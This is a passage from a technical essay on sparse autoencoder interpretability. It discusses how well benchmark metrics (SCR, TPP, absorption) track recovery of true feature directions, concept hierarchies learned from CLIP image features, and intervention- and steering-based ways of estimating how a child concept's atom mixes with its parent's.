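| Sparse probing | 1, 4, 16 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.82 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

With 500 latents removed, SCR tended to rank better dictionaries lower. Even with 10 removed, where the correlation was good, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an ideal SAE that Chanin constructed from the true atoms of the 4,096 most common concepts, with exactly correct activations. TPP with 10 latents was unrelated to recovery of the atoms and had a correlation of −0.69 with F1.

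Results on Gemma-2-2B support the same conclusion. Chanin measured four SAEs repeatedly while training them on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents removed, both metrics fell during training, as if the SAEs were getting worse.

Small differences between designs are hard to measure. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each and evaluated them with 34 metrics. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. For several others, a different variant scored best in each repetition.

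The SCR and TPP results therefore add little to the case for Matryoshka SAEs. The lower absorption rate is still evidence for them, since Chanin didn't examine that metric. But the absorption rate measures whether the parent's latent still represents the parent concept on the child's inputs, and a low rate doesn't determine the direction of the child's latent.

### Hierarchies learned from images

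Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six SAE designs on image representations from three models, including CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents. For CLIP, the researchers used 500,000 images to find parent-child pairs and another 500,000 to evaluate them. They linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was active on at least 90% of the child's inputs, weighted by the child's activation. This criterion is a form of activation coverage, so some pairs may be false.

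The table gives averages over three training runs for four of the designs on CLIP. The third row is a Matryoshka SAE variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size. The gated SAE has its own hierarchy.

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
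| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Gated | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

The Matryoshka SAE with nested sizes, the kind that reduced absorption in Gemma, had fewer parent features than the plain TopK SAE. Grandien and colleagues found that it learned mostly abstract features. The variant with nested sparsity had the deepest hierarchy, such as birds, then chickens, then roosters, hens and eggs.

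The gated SAE guaranteed that a parent was active whenever its child was, but the pairs made little sense. Grandien and colleagues checked whether the images that activated a child were more alike than those that activated its parent, as they should be if the child is more specific. In the gated SAE, they almost never were. Any two latents that are active together can satisfy a gate, so a gate doesn't guarantee that one concept is a kind of the other.

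They also found what they call soft absorption. In the Matryoshka SAEs, parents usually remained active, but often more weakly when a child's activation was stronger. We would expect this pattern from a negative λ, because the parent's coefficient is z_p + λz_c.

Two of their metrics measure soft absorption. One is the share of joint activations in which the parent is at least as strong as the child, and the other is the rank correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child. Both assume that evidence for a specific concept is also evidence for the general one, which is reasonable for activations that represent confidence.

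However, these metrics can score a wrong atom higher than the true one. Suppose the true strengths of *city* and *capital* vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 on capitals. With the true atoms, the parent is at least as strong as the child on 50% of capitals, and the correlation is zero. At λ = 1, these figures rise to 79% and 0.7, even though the child's atom is 45 degrees from the true one. The scores improve because the activations follow the expected pattern more closely, which a dictionary can achieve by moving away from the true atoms.

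### Interventions on the sources

Interventions could determine λ without an assumption about angles. Ahuja and colleagues also study data in which an intervention sets one source to a fixed value while the others keep varying. They assume the same conditions on the mixing as in their result on independent support.

When an intervention holds one source at a fixed value, a model provably recovers that source, up to scale and a constant shift, if it reconstructs both the ordinary and the intervened data and one of its coordinates stays constant on the intervened data. The learner doesn't need to know which source was fixed or at what value.

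The last step of the proof uses the fact that, under its conditions, each learned coordinate is a weighted sum of the true sources plus a constant. If a coordinate stays constant while all the sources except zᵢ vary freely, the weights on those other sources must be zero, so the coordinate depends only on zᵢ.

For the nested pair, the learned coordinate for *city* is z_city + λz_capital. If we hold the strength of *city* fixed while *capital* varies, this coordinate stays constant only if λ = 0. But if fixing *city* at zero also forces *capital* to zero, nothing varies and we learn nothing about λ.

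An intervention on the child can instead supply the missing combination of values. If it makes *capital* sometimes occur without *city*, some activations lie directly along a_capital. Ahuja and colleagues prove a weaker result for interventions that only make a source's range independent of its causes, where the estimate may still mix a few sources.

Biologists can switch off a gene and robots can move an object, but nobody has direct control over the sources in a language model. The closest substitute is to edit the text. If we replace "Lyon" with "Paris", the text is still about a city, and the change in the activation should contain the direction of *capital*. (Other differences between the two cities should average out over many pairs.)

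This procedure assumes that the network represents *city* equally strongly for capitals and other cities. If it represents *city* twice as strongly for capitals, the change is a_capital + a_city instead of a_capital alone. The theorem requires the strength of *city* inside the network to stay fixed, but editing the text only ensures that the place described is still a city.

### Adding the child's atom directly

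Researchers can also change the activation itself, by adding a vector to it and observing what the model does next. The interventions in the theorem instead change the sources, which the unknown mixing turns into a new activation that therefore contains information about the atoms. When researchers choose the new activation themselves, it provides no information about the atoms, and only the response of the later layers can provide any.

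The two candidate directions for *capital* in the running example are a_capital and a_capital + a_city. The table gives the activation that results from adding each of them, with all strengths equal to 1:

| Starting point | After adding a_capital | After adding a_capital + a_city |
|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | a_capital alone, which never occurs | an ordinary capital |
| Ordinary city | an ordinary capital | *city* at double strength, which never occurs |

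In two of the four cases, the result is the activation of an ordinary capital. The later layers then respond as they would to a text about a capital, so we learn nothing we couldn't have learned from such a text. Only the two activations that never occur can provide new evidence about λ.

A test could add either a_capital or a_capital + a_city to a token with neither concept, then measure how strongly the model treats the token as a city and how strongly it treats it as a seat of government. If later layers read the concepts separately along these directions, adding a_capital should affect only the seat-of-government measure, while adding a_capital + a_city should affect both.

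The effects could also give an estimate of λ. Suppose that adding a_city raises the city score by 2.0 and adding a_capital raises it by 0.5. If the effects combine linearly, a_capital − 0.25a_city would leave the city score unchanged, so λ would be 0.25. The vectors differ in length, so a fair comparison would have to match them on both total length and the amount of a_capital, and include random vectors as a control.

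Such an experiment could show that later layers distinguish the two vectors, and could identify which direction changes one behavior without changing the other. A dictionary trained on the activations alone can't provide this evidence about how the network uses them.

It would be harder to conclude that the direction with no effect on the city score is the true atom. If every capital in the training data is a city, a later layer might compute *city* from *capital*. Adding a_capital would then raise the city score even if the vector had no *city* component. Measuring the city score at several later layers might help, since this computation takes at least one layer. The opposite error is also possible, because a later layer might use *capital* only when *city* is present, so that adding a_capital alone would have no effect.

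Training doesn't constrain how the network responds to activations that never occur, so two networks that behave identically on every text could give different values of λ. The estimate might also depend on the prompt, the layer or the size of the added vector.

Existing steering experiments don't settle the question. The *HiPACE* interventions don't show whether a child's vector contains the parent's direction or the model infers the parent category. The side effects that Mueller and colleagues found have several possible causes.

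The test would be most convincing if the strengths vary in real text, because some capitals would then have a weak *city* component and activations close to a_capital alone. Researchers could add a_capital with smaller and smaller amounts of a_city and check whether the model's behavior changes smoothly as the activations leave the range that real text produces. A sudden change at the edge of that range would suggest that the result comes from the unnatural activation rather than from how the network normally uses the direction.
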